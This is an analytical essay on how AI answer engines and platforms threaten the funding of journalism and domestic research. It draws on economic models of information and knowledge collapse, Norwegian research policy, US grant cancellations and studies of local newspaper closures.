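Advertising used to cover much of the gap. Newspapers printed news to attract readers and sold the readers' attention to advertisers, so even people who paid nothing for the news brought in money. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call this a "peculiar, but workable, solution" to the public-good problem. It was always imperfect, because publishers found that entertainment could attract more readers than careful reporting. Then search engines and social networks drew the same attention without employing reporters. As a result, global companies now earn three times as much from advertising in Norway as Norwegian newspapers do.

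MediaPolicy.ca's *Is an AI asteroid coming for Canadian news journalism?* (2026) describes a bargain in which Google and Meta got free links to fill their pages, and publishers got free distribution, which they could turn into advertising income and subscriptions. AI answers weaken this exchange because readers may not need to click the link.

Publishers were already losing visits before AI answers became common. *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI* (Şimşek, 2026), a background paper for the Forum on Information and Democracy, reports that visits to publishers from Facebook fell by 43% over three years and those from X by 46%. It also quotes a projection that visits from search engines will fall by more than 40% in the next three years. There is evidence for the mechanism behind this projection, since people are nearly twice as likely to follow a link to a source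 when Google shows no AI summary above the results. So the example's assumption that summaries would halve the number of payers was not far-fetched, though losing a click does not always mean losing a subscriber.

Standalone chatbots send publishers very few visitors. *Journalism Zero* (2025), a study from the Tow Center at Columbia University's journalism school, cites a February 2025 figure from TollBit, a marketplace where publishers deal with AI firms. By that figure, AI search tools sent 95.7% less click-through traffic than ordinary Google search. TollBit has a commercial interest in publishers' worries about lost traffic, but the traffic-measuring firms Comscore and Similarweb also found that chatbots supplied a negligible share of visits to news sites.

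In the Reuters Institute's survey, more than four in ten of those who use chatbots for news said they regularly click through to the source. TollBit's data suggest that people click much less than they say, although its figures cover searches of every kind, not just news.

The survey also found that people who click through from chatbots are less likely than those who click from search or social media to want more detail, and more likely to want to verify the news or learn about its source. If readers visit publishers because they doubt an assistant's answer, publishers will lose some of these visits as assistants become more accurate. Google shows links to news stories instead of AI summaries on searches for breaking news, but it does show summaries on searches for the background to a story.

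### A model of information collapse

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. They assume that producers earn money only when people visit them, that information goes out of date, and that each producer ignores its effect on what everyone else knows. In the simplest version all information is true. Society has a stock of information, Q, which grows as producers publish and shrinks as old information loses its relevance:

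change in Q = I − δQ

Here δ is the rate at which information goes out of date, and I is the flow of new information, which depends on what producers can earn:

I = [(1 − λ) × v/c]^(1/(ε − σ))

Lambda (λ) is the share of people's reading time that goes to platforms and AI assistants rather than to the producers themselves. The ratio v/c is the value of new information divided by the cost of producing it. In the exponent, the constant ε describes how quickly costs rise as a producer publishes more, and the constant σ describes how quickly readers tire of extra material.

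The model's main results depend on how Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet assume v/c changes with how much a society knows. The ratio is close to zero when a society knows very little, because research and reporting build on existing knowledge. It rises as people learn more, then falls once producers have found most of what is easy to find. A society that knows enough can therefore keep replacing information that goes out of date, but if its knowledge falls below a certain level, its stock of information shrinks to nothing, which they call an information collapse.

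The paper's charts use illustrative numbers that do not describe any real country. With these numbers, the stock of information settles at about 6.2, in arbitrary units, if intermediaries take 20% of people's reading time, and at about 5.0 if they take 40%. Extending the same formula gives about 3.5 at 50%, and at 51% no stock above zero can sustain itself. Information could therefore decline gradually for years and then collapse after one more small loss of visits.

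AI also makes information easier to find, process and pass on, which has an ambiguous effect on how much is produced. It encourages producers to publish more, but if everyone learns a new fact at once, there is less to gain from discovering it first. People might know more at first, because each can find a larger share of the existing information, but less later, because less is produced.

In the second version of the model, producers can also publish lies, which cost less than the truth. Some consumers can spot lies and ignore them, while the rest cannot. Let ω be the share who can spot lies, and θ the cost of a lie as a fraction of the cost of the truth. If both groups value new information equally, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's condition for a market with no lies simplifies to:

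ω + θ > 1

Suppose 70% of people can spot lies and a lie costs 40% as much as the truth. The sum is 1.1, and lying is profitable only when the sum is below 1. If AI then cuts the relative cost of a lie to 20%, the sum falls to 0.9 and lies appear. With the value of σ used in the charts, about two-thirds of new information would then be false. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect AI to lower the relative cost of lies, and think it will probably also reduce the share of people who can spot them, because fakes are improving faster than people's ability to detect them.

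The model does not include a subsidy, but in this example one that halved the cost of truthful reporting would raise θ from 20% back to 40%, and lying would be unprofitable again. That works only if the money goes only to truthful producers, and governments are not always good at identifying them.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out subscriptions, the main way many newspapers have replaced lost advertising. It also leaves out reputation. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite a field experiment in which concern about AI-generated misinformation lowered people's trust in news overall but raised demand for the most trusted outlets. Trusted outlets might therefore gain as misinformation spreads. AI companies make no decisions in the model either. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet suggest that an AI monopolist would have reason to leave publishers enough income to keep producing, while competing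 AI companies might not.

The most important omission for the funding argument is producers whose income doesn't depend on visits. A public broadcaster financed by a fee, or a university hydrologist, keeps working when readers get the findings from ChatGPT instead of the original page. Public money would therefore keep some information flowing even if λ rose high enough to ruin every commercial publisher.

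In *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem"*, Wei Li (2025), an economist at the University of British Columbia, likes the original paper's framework but notes that without even rough estimates of the main quantities, the reader is "left unsure how large the effects might be". The original paper also gives no threshold at which the gain from spreading information outweighs the loss of visits. It shows that a collapse is possible, but doesn't establish that any country is near one.

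Li also separates news from research. Attention pays for most news, while patents, licences, subscriptions and grants pay for research. A drug company can patent a molecule and recover its costs. Nobody can patent the finding that a particular river now floods more often, so a market left to itself would produce little of that kind of research with or without AI. The threat to visits is therefore mainly a reason to fund journalism, while the reason to fund research on domestic questions is the older argument that it is a public good. Li thinks the difference might shrink if assistants become the usual way to find all kinds of knowledge and researchers lose control over how others use their work.

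### The knowledge-collapse model

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives a similar warning, but its argument doesn't involve newspapers or advertising. It studies the knowledge that people create while learning for themselves. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own software and may also post the solution on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The fix is context-specific knowledge, and the post adds to general knowledge. But programmers do the work to get the fix, and most of the benefit of the post goes to strangers.

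AI that gives good personal recommendations replaces the effort people put into learning. Each person is better off at first because they get a good answer without the work, but fewer people add to the general knowledge that makes personal advice useful. Someone who does not know what a bond is will struggle to use even excellent advice about their own investments. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if people cut their learning sharply when AI improves, a community can lose its general knowledge. Above a certain level of AI accuracy, this happens however much general knowledge the community starts with. People are best off when AI is moderately accurate.

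Pooling knowledge more effectively always helps in this model. MIT's Stone Center, which published the paper, gives public forums, open repositories and internet search as examples in its summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026). It adds that larger and better-connected communities face less risk. If so, speakers of small languages face more risk than speakers of English. A separate paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), finds that replacing specialised local systems for pooling knowledge with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject.

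There is some evidence that people are sharing less. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critical appraisal of the model, cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite falling activity on Wikipedia articles that ChatGPT can replace. Neither decline shows that society knows less, since many of the missing posts may have repeated old answers. The appraisal also raises two objections to the model. The first is that its result depends on how much people reduce their effort when AI improves, which nobody has measured. The second is that it assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer the second objection in an extension where AI does create knowledge. In that extension, general knowledge never falls to zero, but it still declines unless AI is a perfect substitute for human effort.

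As a remedy, the Stone Center describes a temporary moratorium on AI that gives personal recommendations, followed by a permanent cap on that AI's accuracy. The appraisal calls this politically infeasible and prefers better pooling of validated human knowledge, which is closer to what public funding of open research can do.

Stiglitz and Acemoglu have both gone further in public than in their models. With nine other economists, they signed a statement published in the Malaysian newspaper The Star as *The global information crisis poses a dire threat* (2025). They argued that market forces alone cannot sustain public interest media and that supporting such media is one of the most cost-effective ways to keep economies working well. Their models support the first claim more than the second, because without estimates they cannot show what a subsidy would return per euro.

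### Subscriptions

Subscriptions deal with the public-good problem by shutting out people who do not pay. This works best for large titles, because an investigation costs the same however many people read it. If a national newspaper had 30,000 readers willing to pay €4 for the hypothetical €20,000 investigation, it would earn €120,000. If AI summaries halved that number, it would still earn €60,000, three times the cost. The local paper could not cover its costs with or without AI summaries.

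Paywalls also waste part of the work's value. At €4, the local newspaper would turn away 12,000 residents it could serve at almost no extra cost, and an AI assistant may be unable to retrieve the article. Even in Norway, subscriptions have replaced only part of the lost advertising revenue. In neighbouring Sweden, the number of journalists fell by nearly a quarter between 2013 and 2019, while the public broadcasters kept their newsroom staffing steady, Rodney Benson reports in *Why public funding still matters for journalism in a democracy*, an opinion article in Current, a magazine about American public media. Benson, a sociologist at New York University who has compared media ownership in Sweden, France and the United States, says subscription-funded outlets have little reach beyond their paywalls.

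### Payments from AI companies

Some AI companies pay publishers for the content they take. OpenAI has agreements with the *Financial Times*, Axel Springer and News Corp, all large publishers. Şimşek finds that the deals go mostly to publishers with lawyers and bargaining power, while local and independent outlets are largely excluded. When the Tow Center interviewed people in news and technology in 2024, their opinions on licensing ranged from "a really scary moment for journalism" to "it could be free money".

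MediaPolicy.ca, a Canadian blog, draws on work by Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and notes that the prices paid for publishers' archives are confidential. A small publisher therefore cannot find out what its archive is worth. Private settlements may also prevent court rulings that would have established a right to payment for everyone. Many publishers are suing, but victory is far from certain because American courts have tended to be generous to companies that transform other people's work.

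Technology companies have withdrawn funding for news before. Google in 2020 and Facebook in 2021 each promised $1 billion for news over three years. Facebook then chose not to renew its licensing agreements, and in 2023 its parent company, Meta, blocked news in Canada after a law there required platforms to pay for it. A newsroom that relies on an AI licence to hire staff risks losing that money in the same way.

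In principle, a local newspaper has something valuable to sell because it may be the only source for a story. An AI assistant that loses access to one national newspaper can usually find the same news in another. But each local story interests few users, and negotiating with thousands of small publishers is expensive. Collective licensing, in which one body negotiates for many publishers, would reduce that cost.

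### Cheaper reporting

AI might cut the cost of journalism enough to close the gap. Before AI summaries appeared, the local newspaper in the invented example would have needed to cut the cost of its investigation by 40%, to €12,000. Afterwards, it would need to cut the cost by 70%, to €6,000.

Newsrooms use AI to analyse large datasets, translate, write headlines and summaries, convert stories into other formats and draft routine text, according to the Tow Center. Most of these tasks come after a reporter has the facts. Data analysis is the exception, and it could make some investigations much cheaper, especially for a newsroom of two or three people who could never read ten years of council invoices themselves. AI is less help in persuading a frightened employee to talk or getting a council to release documents. The same tools also make fabrication cheaper, probably by a larger margin, because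 someone inventing a story does not need the employee or the documents.

### Philanthropy

Donors already pay for some of the best American reporting. The Institute for Nonprofit News has more than 500 member newsrooms. Benson and colleagues analysed 3,450 articles published in 2015 and 2016 by 51 outlets in the United States, Sweden and France. They found that outlets owned by non-profit and other civil-society groups tended to prioritise public affairs and investigations more than commercial outlets did, especially if they relied on donations.

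Donations are small compared with public funding. When the US Congress cancelled $1.1 billion that it had approved for public broadcasting over two years, donors gave $70 million more than before and foundations pledged another $37 million, together equal to about a tenth of the loss. Even if donors gave the extra $70 million again in the second year, the total would replace only about a sixth.

Most American non-profit newsrooms also have tiny budgets and audiences. Readers of the well-known ones, such as ProPublica and the *Texas Tribune*, are about as rich and educated as *New York Times* subscribers, even though the articles are free. Philanthropy is less of an option elsewhere. Benson calls the amounts donors give to news in Sweden and France insignificant beside the American total.

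## What a country's own researchers contribute

Newspapers can sell subscriptions, but hardly anyone would pay for a survey of how Norwegian children use the internet, so the state funds one. Three ministries are giving the University of Oslo NOK 3.5 million for EU Kids Online, which asks children and parents about their internet use, according to Kunnskapsdepartementet's *Tildelingsbrev 2026* (2025), the Norwegian education ministry's annual funding letter to the university. A German university would have little reason to survey Norwegian children. If nobody surveyed them, a reporter or an AI assistant answering a question about them would have to rely on figures from other countries.

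Research capacity is a country's ability to produce and judge knowledge, together with the researchers, institutions, data and funding that support it. A country's own researchers can collect domestic facts, judge foreign findings, advise journalists and officials, study misinformation at home and test AI systems in the national language.

### Facts about one country

In its long-term plan for research and higher education for 2023–2032, the Norwegian Government gives the country's researchers a particular responsibility for Norwegian and Sámi language, culture, history and economy, and for regional questions. Health and law also need research specific to the country. Norway's public health institute has warned that researchers know too little about the environment's part in spreading antibiotic resistance in Norway, and measurements from another country's rivers would not fill that gap.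 In 2022 a committee under Anine Kierulf recommended changes to the Norwegian act that protects academics' freedom to speak about their subjects. Foreign scholars could have described how other countries protect that freedom, but the work also required knowledge of the Norwegian act.

Official statistics also give journalists something to check claims against. A fact-checker can test a politician's claim about school dropouts only if somebody has counted them. The counting has to start early, because nobody can tell whether this winter's hospital admissions are unusual without figures from ordinary years. The Norwegian Government concluded from the coronavirus pandemic that officials need faster access to statistics in a crisis, and that researchers must be able to summarise the evidence for politicians quickly. The Ministry of Education and Research (Kunnskapsdepartementet) now makes universities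 responsible for "knowledge preparedness", the ability to supply sound and relevant knowledge in time for decisions in a crisis.

A finding about Norway can still be hard for Norwegians to use if it is published only in English. In the second part of the plan, the Norwegian Government worries that Norwegian has lost ground to English in research and higher education, and that graduates will struggle to explain their subjects to the public. The University of Bergen's free online collection of Norwegian academic terms should help. The test of chatbots in Hindi lends some support to the Government's concern, because the chatbots often relied on English sources and got details wrong. If a hydrologist publishes only in English, people searching in Norwegian may find poorer sources, although the Hindi test covered news and not research.

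### Using other people's research

In 2019 only South Korea spent more public money on research and development than Norway, as a share of its economy. Even so, researchers elsewhere produce most of what Norwegians need to know. The usual explanation for why such a country still needs its own researchers comes from a theory about companies. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1990 that a company's own research gives it both new products and staff who can recognise useful knowledge from outside, absorb it and apply it. They called this ability absorptive capacity. It depends mostly on what the staff already know, because people learn new things by connecting them to familiar ones. A company that stops working in a field may therefore not notice when the field becomes important.

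Suppose a foreign research group publishes a better projection of heavy rainfall in northern Europe. Someone in Norway has to notice that it matters for landslides, understand how uncertain it is, and know which slopes will give way when the ground is wet. Records of past landslides will not be enough, because the Norwegian Government expects that heavier rain could bring landslides to areas that have not had them before. The foreign group has no reason to map the slopes at risk, and a municipality with no geologists to call may never hear of the projection.

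Cohen and Levinthal studied firms, so applying their idea to a whole country is an analogy. But the Norwegian Government similarly writes that published research has grown explosively while society's ability to absorb it has not kept up. If that is right, paying for one more study may help less than paying someone who can tell a school or a hospital which existing studies apply to it.

### Experts within reach

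Reporters on deadline need a researcher they can reach quickly, who speaks the language and knows the local situation. Norwegian researchers have had little to gain from talking to reporters, and the government has tried to change that. In 2025 it removed publication counts from the formula for universities' core funding. The Norwegian Ministry of Culture and Equality says universities may now give outreach more weight in hiring.

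Fear, as well as incentives, can keep researchers from communicating their work. In a survey by Norway's Institute for Social Research, some researchers said their main reason for hesitating to do so was fear that journalists would distort their work to fit an angle. Others face harassment and threats. The Norwegian Government also suggests that temporary contracts may lead academics to censor themselves. In 2021, 12.7% of academic staff at Norwegian universities and colleges had such contracts, compared with 8% of the whole workforce. A country could therefore fund many more researchers and still have few who will talk to the press about contentious subjects such as immigration or wind farms.

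A country's own researchers need not be citizens. The share of researchers in Norway with a foreign background rose from 18% in 2007 to 29% in 2018, and the government credits them with improving Norwegian research. But in 2018 they held almost half of the temporary university posts and only about a fifth of the permanent ones, so some will probably leave before they know the country well enough to advise a local newspaper.

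### Studying misinformation at home

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment has analysed attempts to influence recent Norwegian elections. From such work, officials can learn whether a threat described in American reports exists in Norway. Most research on disinformation comes from the United States or concerns it, and a remedy that works there may not suit a country where people trust institutions more.

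The Norwegian Ministry of Culture and Equality admits that Norwegian research on disinformation has gaps. Scholars from different disciplines define disinformation differently, which makes their findings hard to compare. Influence campaigns can run in secret for years, so a study of one election may miss them. The ministry is considering a research centre that would follow public debate over the long term. The Research Council of Norway has no programme specifically for disinformation and funds projects on the subject from its broader budgets.

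### Testing AI systems in the national language

Somebody also has to find out what AI assistants tell Norwegians in Norwegian. The companies that sell the assistants have a stake in the results, and they gain more from testing languages with more speakers. Independent testers need to write questions as local people would ask them, establish the right answers, judge the replies, and repeat the work whenever the products change.

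Local knowledge matters at each stage. Nordic researchers and fact-checkers in NORDIS spotted chatbots citing pro-Russian sites in Finnish and Danish because they could read the answers and recognise the sites. In Hungary, MJRC's researchers needed to know the public broadcaster's history to judge whether an assistant was right to warn users about it.

Academic researchers could also improve on the EBU's study, in which some journalists may have graded more strictly than others, by having two people grade each answer separately and measuring how often they agree. They can also calculate how many answers they need. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 25% to 20% requires about 1,100 independent answers in each round. The BBC used only a few hundred in each of its two tests, so chance may explain part of the improvement it found.

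If a specialist needed ten minutes to check an answer, checking 1,100 answers would take about 180 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. Finding a specialist who knows the right answers is harder, because training one takes years.

The Norwegian Ministry of Culture and Equality plans one or more centres to study AI's effects on society, as part of a Research Council call for four to six AI centres. The ministry's examples of possible topics include AI's influence on democracy, trust and the welfare state, but not regular tests of commercial assistants in Norwegian.

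### What stopped in the United States

In April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research outside medicine, cancelled hundreds of grants. Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) put the total at around 430 grants worth some $328 million. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, counted 402 grants and $233 million, according to The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025). DOGE described the $233 million as savings, so that figure may leave out money researchers had already spent.

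Nearly two dozen of the cancelled projects dealt with disinformation, election security and related subjects. Others developed ways to detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. According to Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, the psychologist Maddy Jalbert was eight months into a two-year fellowship to test ways of countering online misinformation when it was cancelled. Another cancelled project worked with communities to study how extreme heat affects them. Foreign researchers rarely collect local information of this kind.

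The NSF said that research on combating misinformation could be used to infringe Americans' right to free speech. The worry has some basis, because platforms can use such research to decide which posts to remove. But Norwegian officials see such research as a guard against excessive measures such as censorship. Who is right probably depends on who uses the findings. Cancelling the research also stops people from learning whether milder methods, such as those Jalbert was testing, would work.

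People other than scientists made some of these decisions. According to FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026), federal records indicate that DOGE initiated terminations across the agency and that the White House also flagged awards to cut. The administration has since funded subjects it prefers, including research on alleged links between gender dysphoria and violence, which Quinn describes in *Vaccine Injuries, 5G Harms and More* (2026). A larger research budget can therefore make misinformation worse if politicians choose the questions to fit conclusions they already hold. The Kierulf Committee's rule for Norway was that academic peers should judge research quality and that the state should not do so through political decisions.

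American courts have reversed some of the cuts. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of medical research, had illegally ended hundreds of grants (Waldman, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration's Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*, 2025). The Supreme Court let those cancellations stand that August while the case continued. But in November 2026 it left in place orders to restore roughly $1 billion in grants to the University of California (LAist, *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies*, 2026). Researchers have also sued over a plan to phase out the NSF office that funds 64% of American social science research (Law360, *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit*). Even a successful lawsuit may come too late for a project whose staff have found other jobs.

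Norway had a milder scare in 2022, when financial trouble at the Research Council left academics afraid that they couldn't carry out important projects or hire new colleagues. Universities had come to depend heavily on a single funder, so its problems threatened research that nobody had targeted.

### Trust in scientists

An expert can help people resist false claims only if they believe the expert. Cologna and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. They asked 12 questions about whether scientists are competent, honest, well-meaning and open to other views, and combined the answers into a trust score from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.62, and no country had low trust on average. Of those surveyed, 78% thought scientists qualified to do important research, but only 57% thought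 most scientists honest, and 42% thought they paid attention to other people's views.

In 2018 only 18% of the world's population reported high trust in scientists, according to a survey cited in *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists*. That is compatible with an average in the middle of the scale if most people trust scientists moderately. Trust also varies between neighbouring countries. *Outsciencing the scientists* covers seven European countries and includes questions about the pandemic. Compared with France, the odds that a respondent trusted scientists were 41% higher in Sweden, 21% lower in Germany and 61% lower in Ukraine.

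A 2024 survey by the Research Council of Norway found high trust in research overall, but consistently lower and apparently falling trust in research on climate change and renewable energy. Norway's experts are therefore less persuasive on a subject where false claims are common and the country has large decisions to make.

More education does not seem to reliably raise trust in scientists. Cologna and colleagues found no credible evidence that people trust scientists more in countries where governments spend more on education or pupils know more science. University graduates trusted scientists only slightly more than other people did, and in most countries there was little or no difference. This weakens, but does not refute, the Norwegian argument that familiarity with scientific method protects people. Someone who understands how scientists test claims might become better at spotting false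 ones without becoming more trusting.

None of the studies discussed here links research spending to how many people believe misinformation. Cologna and colleagues measured trust, not belief in particular false claims, and did not test research spending. The Norwegian Ministry of Culture and Equality cites no study of the link in its chapter on research. A convincing study would be hard to do because countries that spend a lot on research also tend to be rich and well educated. It would have to follow the same countries through large changes in funding. The American cuts are one such change, but American politics and AI use were changing at the same time.

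Choosing different research subjects may raise trust more than spending more money. Respondents most wanted scientists to improve public health, followed by solving energy problems and reducing poverty. Those who thought scientists were neglecting these goals tended to trust them less. Cologna and colleagues suggest that funders could raise trust by paying more attention to what the public wants, which would favour research on problems people face at home. But people who already distrust scientists may assume that scientists neglect what matters.

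### Relying on the rest of the world

A small country can leave many questions to researchers elsewhere. If a large, careful trial in Brazil shows that a vaccine works, Norwegian doctors can use the result without repeating the trial. Norway also takes part in European research programmes, which give it access to expertise it could not afford alone.

But a country cannot always hire foreign experts when it needs them, because other countries may need them at the same time. Norway has closed its research reactors at Kjeller and Halden, and dismantling them and disposing of the waste will probably take decades. It has traditionally brought in foreign experts for such work, but several other countries are now planning to dismantle reactors too, and the Norwegian Government reports that these experts have become hard to find. The government plans to strengthen Norwegian research and teaching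 in the field, so it has reason to stress the shortage to justify the spending.

Another country's politics can also cut off the supply of foreign research. In April 2025, governments that relied on American studies of online misinformation lost some of that supply because of a US decision they had no say in.

### The price of breadth

Politicians find it easier to defend a few strong fields than many small ones. Large groups can share equipment, compete for international grants and attract good students, while a department of three may close when one of them retires. Money is also getting tighter. In a letter to Norwegian universities, the Ministry of Education and Research (Kunnskapsdepartementet) tells them to set stricter priorities, including health, teacher training, technology, security and the green transition. But it also asks them to protect small subjects of national importance,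 and to tell the ministry in good time if they are thinking of closing one.

Cohen and Levinthal's theory gives governments a reason to keep funding small subjects. A company cannot know in advance which outside knowledge it will need, so having employees with varied backgrounds makes it more likely that somebody will recognise an important development. A government likewise cannot know whether the next crisis will involve a virus, a foreign war or a dam. Cohen and Levinthal also noted that specialists who share too little knowledge cannot explain their findings to each other. By the same logic, twenty isolated experts may be less useful to a country than ten who regularly work with officials and colleagues in other fields.

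Keeping a small subject alive need not cost much. If five specialists cost NOK 1.5 million each per year (an invented figure), the total of NOK 7.5 million would be about 0.1% of the NOK 7.3 billion that the University of Oslo receives from the ministry for 2026. Twenty such subjects would cost about 2%. The specialists could read the foreign literature, teach students and answer journalists' questions, though they would not produce world-leading research. They would need colleagues abroad to review their work, because in a group of five the only domestic reviewers may be friends or rivals.

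These points are arguments rather than findings. The reactor case shows that one neglected speciality can suddenly matter, but it does not show that countries with many small fields resist misinformation better than countries with a few large ones. The Norwegian Government has also not explained in detail how to choose which subjects to keep. In its *Innspill til Utdannings- og forskningskomiteen om Meld. St 14* (2025), Akademiet for yngre forskere, Norway's academy for young researchers, welcomed the emphasis on academic freedom in the government's latest white paper on research, but called the white paper somewhat vague and mostly descriptive.

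### Experts and AI

AI systems can now match or outperform leading specialists in some research, especially in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof. They can also read foreign papers and explain them in Norwegian. Small countries might gain most from this, because they could get competent advice in fields where they have never had a professor. If so, paying for domestic experts in every subject may be a poor use of money.

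The argument is weak when applied to collecting facts. AI can draft a questionnaire and analyse the replies, but somebody still has to persuade Norwegian parents to take part, install gauges in rivers and negotiate access to hospital records. The test on BBC stories is indirect evidence that missing sources limit assistants more than poor reasoning does, because the chatbots seldom misread the right source but often failed to find it. Those sources existed, so a more intelligent chatbot might have found them, but it could not have found a measurement that nobody had made.

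AI is a more serious rival at judging foreign findings. An assistant that can tell a school which of forty foreign studies apply to it provides some absorptive capacity at almost no cost. The school still has to notice when the assistant is wrong. In the small test with altered questions, some chatbots often accepted the false detail, so an official who knows too little may ask the wrong question and get a fluent answer anyway. Newer models may do better, but a computer cannot check whether a school reform will work in northern Norway the way it can check a proof, so officials will still need people who can judge the advice.

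Experts can also answer for their advice. Parliament can question an epidemiologist who recommended closing schools, and a newspaper can investigate who paid for the epidemiologist's research. This matters for democratic control whether or not the epidemiologist gives better advice than an AI.

AI will probably change what domestic experts do more than it removes the need for them. A country may need fewer people to summarise literature, and more to collect data, test AI systems and explain the results to the public. It would be risky to stop training researchers, even if AI does most of the research. People learn to spot a bad study partly by running studies themselves, and a country that trains nobody for ten years may have few people left who can tell when the AI is wrong. Cohen and Levinthal's theory supports that warning, but AI is too new for anyone to have observed this effect over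 ten years.

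## What local journalism does and what is lost when it closes

Where a town still has local reporters, they attend the council meetings that decide whether a school stays open. Researchers can count school dropouts across a whole country, but they rarely attend these meetings.

### The work of a local newsroom

Most local reporting is routine. Reporters sit through council, court and school board meetings, and they read budgets, audits and planning applications that few residents would open. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness*, measured some of this output by searching the archives of American daily newspapers that later closed or cut back. On average, a paper published about 150 articles a year that mentioned both the budget and the local government, council or mayor, and about 750 that mentioned football. Budget articles fell to around 80 in the year of closure,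 so some of the coverage disappears before the paper does.

Local newspapers have exposed misconduct. Before it closed in 2009, Denver's *Rocky Mountain News* reported that airport employees were collecting wages they had not earned. *The Cincinnati Post*, which closed in 2007, reported that a city manager had altered internal audits of city workers. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter note in *When the local newspaper leaves town* that the *Rocky Mountain News* also broke the story of fraud at Qwest, a large Denver company, a year before federal regulators acted. Reporters who live near a company can get to know its employees and suppliers, and national newspapers often pick up corporate scandals from the local press.

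Local reporters need the same contacts to correct rumours. Suppose a Facebook post claims that a factory has poisoned a town's water. A reporter who knows the waterworks manager can ask for the latest test results that afternoon, while a national fact-checker would probably never see the post.

Reporters also leave a record that others can search. Newspapers followed Abraham Lincoln around Illinois in the 1850s, and historians still study what they printed, according to the Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). Gao and colleagues could read the defunct papers only because a commercial database had kept their articles, and that database does not include every local paper. AI assistants also depend on such records, especially for village and council news that few other outlets cover.

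However, local newspapers do not scrutinise everyone equally. The press near one DuPont chemical plant played down pollution with the toxic chemical C8 when DuPont was by far the area's largest employer. Newspapers earn money from local firms, which buy advertisements, and from the firms' employees, who buy the paper. Gao and colleagues argue that councils have less influence than big employers because they provide little of a newspaper's income. That argument weakens once public money pays for the newsroom, so the design of any grant matters.

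The city of Bell, near Los Angeles, is the best-known American example of what can happen without a local paper. About 37,000 people live there, and half of the households earned less than roughly $30,000 a year. Its newspaper shut in the late 1990s. By 2010 the town manager's salary had risen from $72,000 to $787,637, and the police chief earned 50% more than Los Angeles's. Residents had tried for years to interest the media. The *Los Angeles Times* finally investigated, and within two months prosecutors had charged eight officials with stealing $5.5 million. But the raises had begun in 1993, before the local paper shut, and officials also steal in cities with several newspapers.

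### What closures can show

Researchers can study the effects of losing a newspaper by following the same place before and after its paper closes and checking whether similar places that kept theirs changed in the same way. Comparing towns with and without a newspaper would be misleading, because American counties without a daily tend to be small and sparsely populated and would differ from other counties anyway.

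Gao and colleagues studied how 204 newspaper closures between 1996 and 2015 affected the interest that local governments pay on bonds, which are loans from investors for projects such as schools and water pipes. Investors demand more interest when they think a government may waste the money or fail to repay it.

Before the closures, local governments in counties that later lost a newspaper paid an average of 4.047% on new bonds, compared with 4.062% in counties of the same state that kept their papers. From three years after the closures, the averages were 3.556% and 3.526%. Rates therefore fell by 0.491 percentage points in the counties that lost a paper and by 0.536 points in the others, a difference of 4.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). After adjusting for other differences between the bonds and the places, Gao and colleagues estimated the difference at 5.5 basis points.

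The method assumes that, without the closures, both groups of counties would have changed in the same way. That assumption fails if newspapers close because their towns are getting poorer, since lenders would charge a poorer town more anyway. Gao and colleagues say that closures did not simply follow the economy, but their figures work out to about 14 closures a year during recessions and 10 a year at other times, so the economy probably played some part.

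One study found that a newspaper's closure raised a county's borrowing costs by 7.3 basis points compared with a neighbouring county of similar population that had its own newspaper. A regional slump should have hit both counties, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. Closures raised costs by 10.3 basis points in counties with few newspapers, but had no significant effect in counties with many, where other reporters could still cover the council.

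Finally, they used the spread of Craigslist, a classified advertising website that took income from newspapers but had no obvious direct effect on bond prices. Its arrival raised the chance of a closure by about ten percentage points, and the closures it caused raised borrowing costs by four to six basis points. But Craigslist probably also forced surviving papers to cut reporters. If so, the estimated effect of closures includes some harm from those cuts.

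An interest rate 5.5 basis points higher would cost a local government about $360,000 over ten years on an average bond issue of $65 million. Gao and colleagues' headline figure of $650,000 is based on a rise of ten basis points, which is closer to their estimate for riskier bonds repaid from the income of a single project.

After newspapers closed, county governments also employed about four more people per 1,000 residents, collected $85 more tax per resident and ran deficits $53 per resident larger. Voters may have wanted the extra staff, so these figures alone do not prove waste. Governments also refinanced bonds early more often, in a way that nearly always loses money, which is harder to defend. Borrowing costs rose about as much in states with high internet use as in states with low use, so online sources were not replacing newspapers, at least up to 2015.

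The results apply to daily newspapers. About half of the newspapers that dropped out of Gao and colleagues' data had only switched from daily to less frequent publication, although excluding them made no significant difference. Most of the American newspapers that have closed in recent years were small, and losing a weekly with one reporter may harm a town much less than losing a daily.

### Companies, officials and voters

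Heese and colleagues used a similar method to study companies. They followed 33 daily newspapers that closed outright between 2003 and 2015, and collected records of federal penalties for offences such as unsafe workplaces and pollution at 10,647 factories, shops, mines and other facilities of listed companies. In the three years after a closure, violations at nearby facilities rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, compared with facilities elsewhere. The increases were concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper and at companies that the local press had covered most. A general decline in the area is a less likely explanation, because it should have affected lesser-known companies as well.

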